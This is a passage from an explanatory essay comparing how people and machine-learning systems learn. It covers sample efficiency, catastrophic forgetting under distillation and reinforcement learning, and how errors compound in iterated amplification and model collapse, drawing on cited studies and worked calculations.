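Some people need very little practice. Nam and McClelland (2024), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, taught a Sudoku technique to adults who had never played the game. Participants had to find the digit that must go in a marked cell because no other empty cell in its row or column could hold it. A tutorial explained one puzzle in terms of its particular digits and colours, without stating a general rule. Participants then solved 25 similar puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake, and took a test of 64 more.

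Only about a third of the participants learned the technique, but those who did needed few examples. Half of them were consistently right from the third practice puzzle onwards, and 90% by the tenth. Most of the other participants narrowed the answer to two digits and guessed between them, and were still doing so after 25 puzzles with explanations.

Nam and McClelland's earlier account of the study, *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?* (2021), describes training a neural network designed for Sudoku on the same kind of puzzle. The network needed 300 different puzzles, presented tens of thousands of times in total, to match the solvers' accuracy. It then failed every puzzle that used new digits, though the solvers had no trouble with them. When the researchers rebuilt the network to treat all nine digits alike, 25 puzzles were enough and new digits caused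 no difficulty, but the network still needed 40,000 presentations, or about 1,600 passes through the 25 puzzles.

The rebuilt network needed as few puzzles as the people did, but far more repetition. Whether it needed more practice than they did depends on whether we count puzzles or repetitions.

### Three costs that sample efficiency combines

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. The term does not distinguish between three resources: human decisions, machine-generated examples, and the computation used to generate and learn from those examples. A person who practises alone makes the decisions, produces the examples and learns from them in the same hours. In machine learning, the amounts of the three resources can differ by factors of thousands.

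Distillation can learn little from each example and still require few human decisions. Permutation powering took 7,000 calls to H. Suppose X trained on 20 million questions and a person acting as H needed a minute for each call. The 7,000 calls would take about three working weeks, while answering all 20 million questions at the same pace would take more than 160 working years.

The saving depends on what H has to do. If splitting a question took an hour, as it might for a transport plan, 7,000 calls would take three and a half working years. The count also excludes the time designers spend choosing questions that suit the method.

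Needing many examples becomes a problem again when a machine can't produce them. A computer can generate permutation questions with almost no effort. If each example instead required a week-long experiment on living cells, collecting 20 million would be infeasible, and a student that learned as much from 25 examples as Nam and McClelland's solvers did would be very useful. Amplification avoids this problem only where copies can work out the answers by reasoning.

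### Games played by people and by machines

For *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a network on 49 Atari games, one game at a time. It played each for the equivalent of about 38 days. The professional games tester who set the human standard practiced each game for about two hours, roughly 1/450 as much. The network reached at least three quarters of the tester's score in 29 of the games. People can also learn with less than two hours of practice. Nam and McClelland cite earlier research in which people learned Atari games by reading the instructions or watching an expert for two minutes.

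Self-play removes the need for human examples. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A person who finished ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500, so AlphaGo Zero had about 27 such lifetimes of practice. Some of that practice raised its play above any human's, so the ratio overstates how much it would have needed to match a strong amateur.

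*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to try actions to find out what they do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a system needs the first time it plays with the number people needed. People could solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

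That gap closed within six months. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that scores tripled when a model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened, and use it to plan. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% when it could also carry forward its reasoning.

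So machines no longer always need more attempts than people. However, the benchmark counts only actions, and a model can reason for any length of time between them. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 in computation. On this benchmark, the remaining human advantage is in computation.

Astra also learned these games without any change to its weights. Its discoveries stayed in its notes and reasoning, like a beginner's instructions in declarative memory. To play such a game well at once and without notes, a model would need further training, such as distillation. ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to understand a task in few attempts, which is separate from the ability to compile it from few examples.

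### Many copies practising at once

A person who practises for four hours every day for fifty years accumulates 73,000 hours. Ten thousand copies of a model pass that total in less than eight hours, even if they work no faster than the person. Training can then combine the results of all the copies into one set of weights, whereas ten thousand people who practised in parallel could not merge their memories.

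The copies supply less practice than their number suggests if they tend to do the same thing. Suppose n copies each estimate how good a move is, the estimates are equally reliable, and any two of them have correlation ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent ones. A million copies are also worth about ten, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

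In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight attempts per group, this happens less than 1% of the time to a model that succeeds on half its attempts, but 92% of the time to one that succeeds on 99% of them.

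Developers therefore have to create variety. AlphaGo Zero's designers added random noise to its choice of moves so that its games would not all follow the same lines. In iterated amplification, much of the variety comes from the questions, since copies in different parts of a tree answer different subquestions. The copies still have the same weaknesses, because they share the same weights.

### Learning from a handful of examples

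A network that starts from random weights needs very many examples to learn almost anything. In 2025, several groups showed that a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a huge amount of text, can improve a lot from very few examples.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case. The researchers took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already trained heavily on mathematics, and gave it a single problem to attempt over and over. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems that included this one did no better. The model still needed many attempts, because each update used about a thousand. A thousand updates would take about a million attempts, though people would supply only the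 one problem and its answer.

In a distillation study, *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each, and picked 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on those 1,000 examples raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 8 to 15 out of 30 problems. A student trained on all 59,000 solved 16, and one trained on 1,000 random examples solved 11. These differences are uncertain because the test was so short, but the small set clearly reduced training time, from 394 hours of graphics-processor time to 7. However, the Gemini model had to answer all 59,000 questions before the researchers could choose the 1,000 examples.

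One objection is that such training brings out an ability the model already has and builds no new skill. This is largely true of training on the single problem. Wang and colleagues calculated that only 8.6 of the 37.6 points came from anything beyond learning to give answers in the expected format. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a related model's score on the same test rose by 21.4 points when it was rewarded at random, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. They did not work on models from other families, which presumably had less of this ability to bring out.

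A stricter test of whether training has built a new skill is whether the trained model can solve problems that the original can't solve in any number of tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single try, but that the original models overtook them when each had hundreds of tries. Models that had learned from a stronger model did solve problems that the originals couldn't. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning can also achieve this if it runs for much longer, in this case on 136,000 problems.

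This is fairly encouraging for distillation as a way to add skills, but it suggests that a handful of examples probably won't be enough. Deng and colleagues' small network needed 808,000 examples to learn to multiply without written steps. A thousand examples seem to be enough when the student can nearly do the task already. To need so few, each round of amplification would have to teach something the student can nearly do, and small steps between rounds should help.

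### Should earlier years count as practice?

Nam and McClelland's solvers may also have drawn on their earlier schooling. Of the 40 participants who had taken neither algebra nor geometry at school, none became a solver. This doesn't prove that the courses helped, since people who reason well may be more likely to take them. But if the courses did help, the ten puzzles were the last step in years of learning, and the tutorial did for the solvers roughly what a small curated training set does for a pretrained model.

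A fair comparison would add those years to the human total, but people would still need less language than a network. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would have heard about 1.3 billion words by the age of 25. This is a high estimate, since hardly anyone hears that much speech. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, over ten thousand times as many. However, counting words leaves out what people learn by seeing and handling things, and people begin with a brain that evolution has shaped. Nam and McClelland gave their second network a small head start of this kind by building in the equality of the digits.

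Earlier practice can also be closer to the test than it looks. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that leading models had in effect practised for its two previous benchmarks, perhaps on millions of similar puzzles generated by other models. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours those puzzles use, although nobody had told it the mapping or named the benchmark. We would be less impressed by a person who seemed to pick up a game in five minutes if we learned that they had spent years on near copies of it.

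The main difference between pretraining and schooling is that a developer can pretrain a network once and copy it as often as needed, whereas each new student has to learn algebra from the beginning. Both should be counted when comparing how well learners use their experience, but both can be left out when comparing how much practice it takes to teach one more skill. In that second comparison, a pretrained network does much better against Anderson's LISP students than X did.

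## Does learning a new skill erase old ones?

Even if a skill takes few examples to learn, adding it isn't worthwhile if the learner loses other skills in the process. People can add new production rules without changing the old ones, but a network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training it on something new can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of old abilities.

### How people lose skills

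People lose skills largely by not using them. In a 1998 review of 189 results from 53 articles, the loss was 0.01 standard deviations immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then do worse than about 92% of newly trained people. People lost less skill at physical or speed-based tasks than at tasks that depend on thinking or accuracy.

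Later reviews give a less clear picture. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results and found an average effect of −0.38. Losses were small within a day (−0.08) and ranged from −0.24 to −0.84 over longer gaps, but did not grow steadily with the length of the gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) reviewed 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It notes that earlier reviews used a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short gaps, so their figures for long gaps are uncertain.

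Long training seems to protect a skill. A review by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment in which people had to follow a moving target. After up to five days of training, people who rehearsed the whole task kept the skill better than those who rehearsed part of it or none. After ten days of training, rehearsal made no difference. This fits the common experience of still being able to ride a bicycle after many years without riding one.

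A new skill can also interfere with an old one. A driver who moves to a country where the steering wheel is on the other side may reach for the door instead of the gear lever, and may do the same again after moving back, though the old habit usually returns quickly. Unlike a person, a network loses nothing through disuse while its weights stay frozen, but it may lose a great deal when it learns something else.

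One theory of why the brain avoids such losses is that it learns at two speeds. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed this theory, called complementary learning systems, in 1995. On their account, the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and then replays it many times to the cortex, which learns slowly. Because the replays are interleaved with older experiences, the cortex can learn the new one without losing what it already holds. The theory mainly concerns facts and events. People with a damaged hippocampus can still learn new movements, so the theory can't fully explain why a skill like cycling lasts.

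### How a network overwrites a skill

A network with two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. It multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Its old skill is to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), which it does with both weights at 1. Its new skill is to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 0), but before training it answers 1. The second input is zero, so only w₁ affects the answer, and training raises w₁ to 3. The network now answers correctly for (1, 0), but its answer for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

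The network could have learned both skills. With w₁ at 3 and w₂ at −1, it would answer both questions correctly, and training that alternated between them would reach those weights. Training on the new question alone does not change w₂.

Let a be the old inputs and b the new ones. A training step on b, with step size η and error e, changes the weights by ηeb. The answer to the old question therefore changes by

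ηe(a · b)

where a · b multiplies the matching inputs and adds the results. If this overlap is zero, the old answer is safe. Here it is 1, and the old answer moves exactly as far as the new one. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, built a small simulated language model on the same principle. One layer of weights serves an old task and a new one, and the experimenters can set the overlap between the tasks anywhere from 0 to 1.

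In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed the effect in a network that had learned to add 1 to other numbers. When they trained it to add 2, it lost the earlier sums. Language models rarely forget so completely, and some abilities they seem to lose may only be hard to reach. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt brought lost abilities back. People often recover rusty skills in much the same way.

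### Why a model's own answers do less damage

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured how their accuracy changed on other tasks, including competition mathematics and two safety tests. Some models learned to copy correct answers written by a much larger Llama model (off-policy distillation). Others learned from their own attempts through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table gives the results for the two largest models in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

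| Model and new task | Gain from copying | Loss elsewhere | Gain from GRPO | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
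| Qwen 7B, Countdown puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation that starts from the fact that many questions have more than one good answer. Suppose a model gives one right answer a probability of 0.4, another right answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.5. Reinforcement learning strengthens the right answers that the model already produces. In the simplest case it keeps their proportions, so they end at 0.8 and 0.2. If the model instead copies an expert who always gives the second answer, that answer goes to 1. Either way the model is now always right, but it has moved much further from its original behaviour in the second case. If π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after training, the distance is

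Σ π log (π/π₀)

with the sum running over all answers. It comes to 0.69 nats for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for copying. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the perfect solution closest to its starting point.

They then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. A small network learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. In this second stage it only had to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4. A curve based on the distance accounted for 93% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, or 96% with π and π₀ swapped in the formula. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58%. For a three-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, chemistry and the use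 of software tools, the swapped version of the distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues' most useful result for distillation came from computing the labels that would make the digit network perfectly accurate while changing it as little as possible. Training the network to copy those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So copying does not have to erase old skills, as long as the teacher's answers are close to what the student might already have produced.

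Chen and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. A model trained on its own correct answers, all collected before training began, still forgot a great deal. If distance explained forgetting, these answers should have been fairly safe, since the model was already likely to give them. Collecting new answers from the current model before each pass through the data largely prevented the forgetting. Chen and colleagues also report that distance from the original model did not always predict forgetting, so it is less clear why new answers help.

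### Can a model teach itself without losing anything?

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and an open question may not have one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with examples. It uses on-policy self-distillation, with a teacher that has read an expert's answer to the question.

On a test of choosing the right software tool, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with an example in view. The model with an example in view, which served as the teacher, still differed from the original model by only 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy the examples. The researchers then taught one model science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. It kept each skill as it learned the next when trained by self-distillation, but when it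 was trained to copy examples, each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

Ordinary copying can also make a model reason less. When Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, was trained to copy medical answers that included no reasoning, its answers shrank from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. When it was trained on the same data with self-distillation instead, it wrote about 4,200 tokens per answer and scored 43.7%. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as copying, and the model still lost some earlier abilities. The method also needs a model that can make good use of an example, and it did worse than copying with a three-billion-parameter model.

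Hübotter and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy self-distillation. On their programming problems, the off-policy student, which copied the teacher's successful programs, rose from 27.9% to 42.7%, while the on-policy student reached 48.8%. On four tests unrelated to programming, the original model averaged 43.5, the on-policy student 42.4 and the off-policy student 41.4. The on-policy student therefore learned more and forgot less, but the one-point difference in forgetting is small, and both students got worse at creative writing.

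Longer sequences of training can go much worse. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Hübotter and colleagues' method to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. After the first stage, the model solved 56.4% of a set of competition problems, compared with 44.7% for a model trained with GRPO. After the fourth, it solved 34.4%, hardly more than the 32.7% it had solved before any training. Its tool-use score, originally 48.9%, ended at 9.9%. When the teacher followed the student's weights more quickly, the model's scores fell almost to zero after the third stage. The GRPO model finished above its starting point in every category.

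Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the solution in the teacher's prompt, which also affects the wording and format that the student learns. They prove that a student that matches such a teacher generally ends up further from the original model than it needs to be to achieve the same success rate. To calculate the extra distance, they compare the teacher's preferences at each token with those of the equally successful model closest to the original, then add up the gaps over the whole answer. GRPO rewards only the final result, so the student's wording can more easily stay the same.

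Training on one subject mostly helped on very similar or very different tasks. As with the driver reaching for the gear lever, the largest drops came on partly similar tasks, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

If on-policy training is not enough by itself to preserve old skills, forgetting may also depend on whose habits the training data reflects. Zuin and colleagues carried out 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks, including base-nine arithmetic in which the student wasn't told the base. When the models learned from reference answers by self-distillation, old abilities were almost equally affected whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, with a median gap of less than one point. Copying the reference answers directly usually taught the new task best, but when it did, it lowered scores on general tests by 3 to 21 points. The teacher's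 text may have been safe because the teacher was nearly the same model as the student.

Training on the teacher's text also worked better when a task contradicted what the model already knew. In base nine, a student that writes its own attempts keeps using base ten, so it seldom reaches the points where the new rule would help. On this task and a similar one with rotated compass directions, the teacher's text raised the gain by a median of eight points.

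How a teacher model was trained can affect its student's other abilities, even when the student writes all the text. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, one by reinforcement learning and the other by copying worked solutions. Each then taught a fresh copy of the original model by on-policy distillation. Both students improved by 13 to 14 points in mathematics. On seven tests of other abilities, the reinforcement-learning teacher's student gained 0.75 points, while the other student lost 4.14, more than the 2.83 its teacher had lost.

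Using a more capable teacher did not better preserve the student's other skills. When a seven-billion-parameter student learned from a stronger model of a different generation, it got slightly worse at mathematics and lost 2.7 points outside mathematics. When it learned from its own reinforcement-trained version, it gained 6.2 points in mathematics and lost 0.2 outside it. Xu and colleagues suggest that the stronger model passed on broad differences in how it responds, most of them unrelated to mathematics.

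Iterated amplification has an advantage here because its teacher consists largely of copies of the student, X. But H′ writes the final answers, and its habits may differ from X's, especially if it learned from people who write quite differently from X. X would then have to learn a different way of responding as well as new skills.

### Keeping old skills through many rounds

Forgetting is especially harmful in iterated amplification because X also helps produce its own training data. Suppose X's accuracy on fifth powers falls from 95% to 80% while it learns tenth powers. The teacher needs two fifth powers for each tenth power, so if X's mistakes are independent, the teacher's accuracy falls from about 90% to 64%. Further training then teaches X the teacher's wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues' training data always included the easier questions, which reduced this danger. A system that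 moved from subject to subject would need some other way to keep its old skills in use.

The approach that takes the least compute is to continue from the old weights and train only on the new round's data. This spends no compute on old skills, but it also does nothing to restore them. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, measured the resulting loss. A student model with 1.5 billion parameters learned logic, mathematics, programming, safety and instruction-following from five expert models, one after another. Across 14 tests, it scored 6.2 points below a student that had learned from all five at once.

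Developers could instead retrain the network on everything collected so far. This lets training find weights that suit old and new tasks together, as alternating between the two questions did in the two-weight example. If each round adds the same amount of data, retraining from scratch in each of ten rounds takes as much training as 55 rounds on new data alone. The older answers also came from weaker versions of X, so retraining on them would reintroduce their mistakes. Running the latest teacher on the old questions could correct some of these mistakes, but would take more computation. Retraining also can't protect abilities that the data never exercised, so if developers start from a pretrained model without its original data, training on the collected answers may still erase some of what that model could do.

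Keeping old models as teachers removes the need to store their answers. In Qiu's replay method, the student also answers questions from earlier subjects while it learns a new one, and a frozen copy from the end of the previous stage scores those answers. Replay recovered 5.8 of the 6.2 lost points when every stage included seven such steps for each earlier subject, but only 3.8 when the earlier subjects shared seven steps. In the shared case, safety, which came fourth, got only one step of review.

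The number of replay steps grows quickly as subjects accumulate. With seven steps per earlier subject, K subjects take

7K(K − 1)/2

replay steps in all, which is 70 for five subjects and 1,330 for twenty. More review also left the student slightly worse at the newest subject. And the previous model can teach only what it still remembers. If each stage preserved 99% of an old skill, about 61% would remain after fifty stages, even though every student had closely matched its teacher.

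Developers can avoid this gradual loss by saving a copy of the model after every stage and using all the copies as teachers at the end. In Qiu's experiment, this recovered 5.9 points in 35 steps, too close to the result of replay to call either better. Combining the two methods made the student as good as one that had learned from all five experts at once. However, developers have to store every copy until the end. A saved copy also brings back its old mistakes, and can't restore a skill the model had lost before the copy was made.

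Developers can also combine the weights of saved models instead of using them as teachers. When Wang and colleagues averaged their model's weights from before and after mathematics training, its score on graduate-level science rose from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to its original 62.9%. Qiu merged all five experts at the end, and the merged model scored more than three points higher than any of the trained students. This case was unusually favourable because all five experts had started from the same model and changed very little. When Qiu instead merged them one stage at a time, the resulting model gave safe replies to only 19.6% of a set of harmful requests.

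A person can't use any of these remedies. Each new skill changes the brain they already have, and they can't return to an earlier state or use their younger self as a teacher. They can rehearse an old skill, but only as it is now. A violinist who has slipped into a bad bow hold will practise the bad hold unless a teacher or an old recording shows what has changed. Developers have to guard against a kind of loss that people mostly avoid, but they can keep an exact copy of the model from before the loss.

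## What corrects a learner trained on its own side's answers?

A saved copy of a model can restore a skill that later training damaged, but this helps only if the skill was right. To find out that it was wrong, a learner needs grounding, which means contact with something outside its own answers. The LISP students had grounding whenever the computer rejected a program, but a mistake that X shares with H′ can pass from one round to the next.

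Grounding can mean feedback from outcomes, such as a program that crashes or a shot that misses. It can also mean perceptual or bodily contact with the things words refer to. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the lack of such contact with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unknown words.

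### Practice without results

People improve little when they can't tell how they are doing. In experiments that Edward Thorndike described in 1931, volunteers with their eyes shut repeatedly tried to draw a line of a set length. Nobody told them how long their lines were, and they didn't get better. Trowbridge and Cason repeated the task in 1932 with different kinds of feedback. Volunteers who heard the size and direction of each error improved most, and those who heard only "right" or "wrong" improved less. Those who heard nothing, or a nonsense syllable, did not improve.

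These volunteers could feel the arm moving and the pencil on the paper, but they couldn't tell from this whether a line was the right length. The Hex program of Anthony and colleagues had no sensory contact with a board, but it received the result of each game. A learner can therefore have bodily contact with a task without learning the outcome, or the reverse, and the outcome matters more for correcting errors.

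Perception still helps, because it often supplies outcomes without anyone asking for them. A cyclist feels the bicycle tilt well before it falls. A copy of X that compares transport plans has information about crowded platforms only if someone has written about them. But language can convey a good deal of this information. People who have been blind from birth can use colour words sensibly because they have learned about colour from others.

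Long experience with poor feedback may even be associated with worse performance. In 2005 Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge and quality of care. In 32 of them, doctors who had practised for longer did worse on every measure. Doctors often don't learn what happened to a patient, so they can keep outdated habits. The older doctors had also trained under older standards, so the review can't show that missing feedback caused their worse performance.

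Feedback doesn't guarantee improvement either. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 607 results in 1996 and found that feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases. People can also compile a bad rule from a successful landing, as Taatgen and Lee's DC-10 example shows. Human compilation therefore works well when outcomes are visible and informative, and it is a precedent for distillation only under that condition.

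### Wins, lookups and human judgement

In expert iteration, corrections come from the rules of the game. Hex can't end in a draw, so every game that the search simulates is a win or a loss, and the search records how often each move led to a win. Anthony and colleagues let the network influence the search by adding a bonus to each move's score:

100 π(a|s) / [n(s,a) + 1]

Here π(a|s) is the network's probability for the move and n(s,a) is the number of simulated games that have tried it so far. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.5, the bonus starts at 50, far more than the move's win rate, which can't exceed 1. After 999 such games, the bonus falls to 0.05. The network's probabilities therefore determine which moves the search tries first, but the results of the simulated games soon outweigh them.

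Iterated amplification has no equivalent of a win. Christiano and colleagues designed it for tasks with no outside measure of a good answer, where the goal is implicit in how a person splits questions and combines the replies. A city could learn how well a transport plan had worked, but each result would take about ten years. Some of the judgements in the plan, such as how much risk to accept, are about values, and no result could prove them wrong.

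The five problems from 2018 had some grounding, because the lookups at the bottom of the tree were always correct. In the shortest-path problem, H also used lookups as checks. To find the distance from x to y, H asked a copy of X for the first point on the way, then looked up whether x linked to that point. If not, H answered "?" instead of building on the mistake.

This check can't catch a real link that starts an unnecessarily long route. H therefore used a separate routine to choose the first step. It compared two candidates, one of them sometimes a random neighbour of x, and kept the one with the shorter distance to the destination. The distances came from X, so a shared error could still go undetected. But shorter distances depended more directly on lookups, and H could find a better route by chance.

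### How errors grow from level to level

A small calculation shows what can happen without such checks. Suppose that every question above the first level splits in two, and that the teacher is right only if both subanswers are right. Suppose also that X copies the teacher's answer correctly 99% of the time. At level one, H answers alone and is always right, so X is right 99% of the time. If aₙ is X's accuracy at level n, then

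aₙ₊₁ = 0.99 aₙ²

and therefore

aₙ = 0.99^(2ⁿ − 1)

At level six the exponent is 63, because each answer depends on 63 successful acts of copying. A copying error rate of one in a hundred therefore lowers accuracy to about 53%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that any wrong subanswer makes the result wrong and that nobody checks anything. H′ could instead ask three copies each subquestion and take the majority answer. It could also test each subanswer and ask another copy if the subanswer fails. The table shows X's accuracy under both remedies. The test in the last column catches 90% of wrong subanswers and never rejects a right one.

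| Level | No checks | Three votes, independent errors | Three votes, half of errors shared | Test that catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 97% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 93% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| 4 | 86% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 5 | 73% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| 6 | 53% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

A much weaker test would be enough. As long as errors are rare, each level without a test roughly doubles the error rate and adds another 1%. If a fraction m of the wrong subanswers gets past the test, the error rate is multiplied by 2m instead of 2. Any test that catches more than half of the wrong subanswers therefore keeps the error rate bounded, at about 1%/(1 − 2m).

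Voting is less dependable because the copies have the same weights. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is unanimous and accuracy at level six is still 53%. H′ could make their errors less similar by rewording a subquestion or splitting it differently. A lookup is better still, since its answer doesn't come from X.

The losses per level in 2018 were slight, perhaps because X copied much more accurately than in this example. If copying succeeded 99.9% of the time, accuracy at level six would be 94% even without checks.

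The example may also be too pessimistic about how a student handles wrong answers. If wrong answers are scattered at random among right ones, a student can learn the rule most answers follow and ignore the exceptions. But the student will learn a consistent error, because it looks like a rule. In 2018, X never became more accurate than its teacher, so it can't have gained much from averaging out mistakes.

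### Models trained on the output of earlier models

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model in a series trains on the previous model's output. They called the resulting decline model collapse. Models lose rare cases in the early stage, and by the late stage their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

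Rare cases can disappear by chance. An expression that makes up one in a thousand items has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand. A model that reproduces the sample exactly will never use it, so no later model can learn it. Errors can also accumulate. If each generation fits a bell curve to a sample from the previous curve, the curve narrows and its centre drifts, because nothing corrects it against the original data.

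Shumailov and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on Wikipedia articles, having it continue passages from them, and training the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Perplexity was 34 for the first model and rose by 20 to 28 points after training on generated text alone. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance declined only slightly.

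Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), pointing out that most such studies threw away the old data in each round. They trained language models on short children's stories and confirmed that performance fell when generated stories replaced the earlier ones. When they instead added the generated stories to the earlier ones, including the originals, performance held steady or improved. Image models still lost some detail, such as glasses on faces, when data was added, but much more slowly than when it was replaced.

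They also analysed a simple linear model. If each round's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after ten rounds is ten times what one round adds. If the data accumulates, round i supplies only a fraction 1/i of it, and the error it adds shrinks to 1/i². The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The original data is essential to this result. Training on ever larger sets of purely generated data gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

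Later work can seem contradictory. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable without real data, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some include any loss of performance, while others require errors to grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic versions, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat.

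AlphaGo Zero trained only on games it played against itself, which shows that human data isn't always necessary. The rules of Go determined who won, so each game still gave the network information from outside itself.

Iterated amplification can't simply keep the real data, because it has no stock of correct answers to hard questions. The nearest equivalents are lookups and the simple questions H answers alone. Keeping those in the training data should help preserve accuracy at the easy levels. It would help less with questions several levels above any with a known answer.

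### Judging answers better than producing them

Checking can supply the missing information, but the checker determines what the model learns. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study models that generate data, discard whatever a verifier rejects, and retrain on the rest. They prove that in a linear model this process converges on the verifier's beliefs.

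Suppose the right value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and the model starts at 8. If each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 9.25, 9.875, 10.19 and 10.34. Its error falls from 2 to 0.125 in two rounds, then rises towards 0.5, so someone who saw only the first two rounds would think the method was working.

Yi and colleagues saw similar early gains in a model that draws handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images and was then retrained 40 times on the best tenth of the images it generated. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier that chose the best tenth had been trained on those same 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

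In iterated amplification, H acts as the verifier, deciding which subanswers to trust and how to combine them. If Yi and colleagues' result applies here, X will move towards H's view of a good answer. That is the aim for questions about values, but X would also learn H's factual mistakes.

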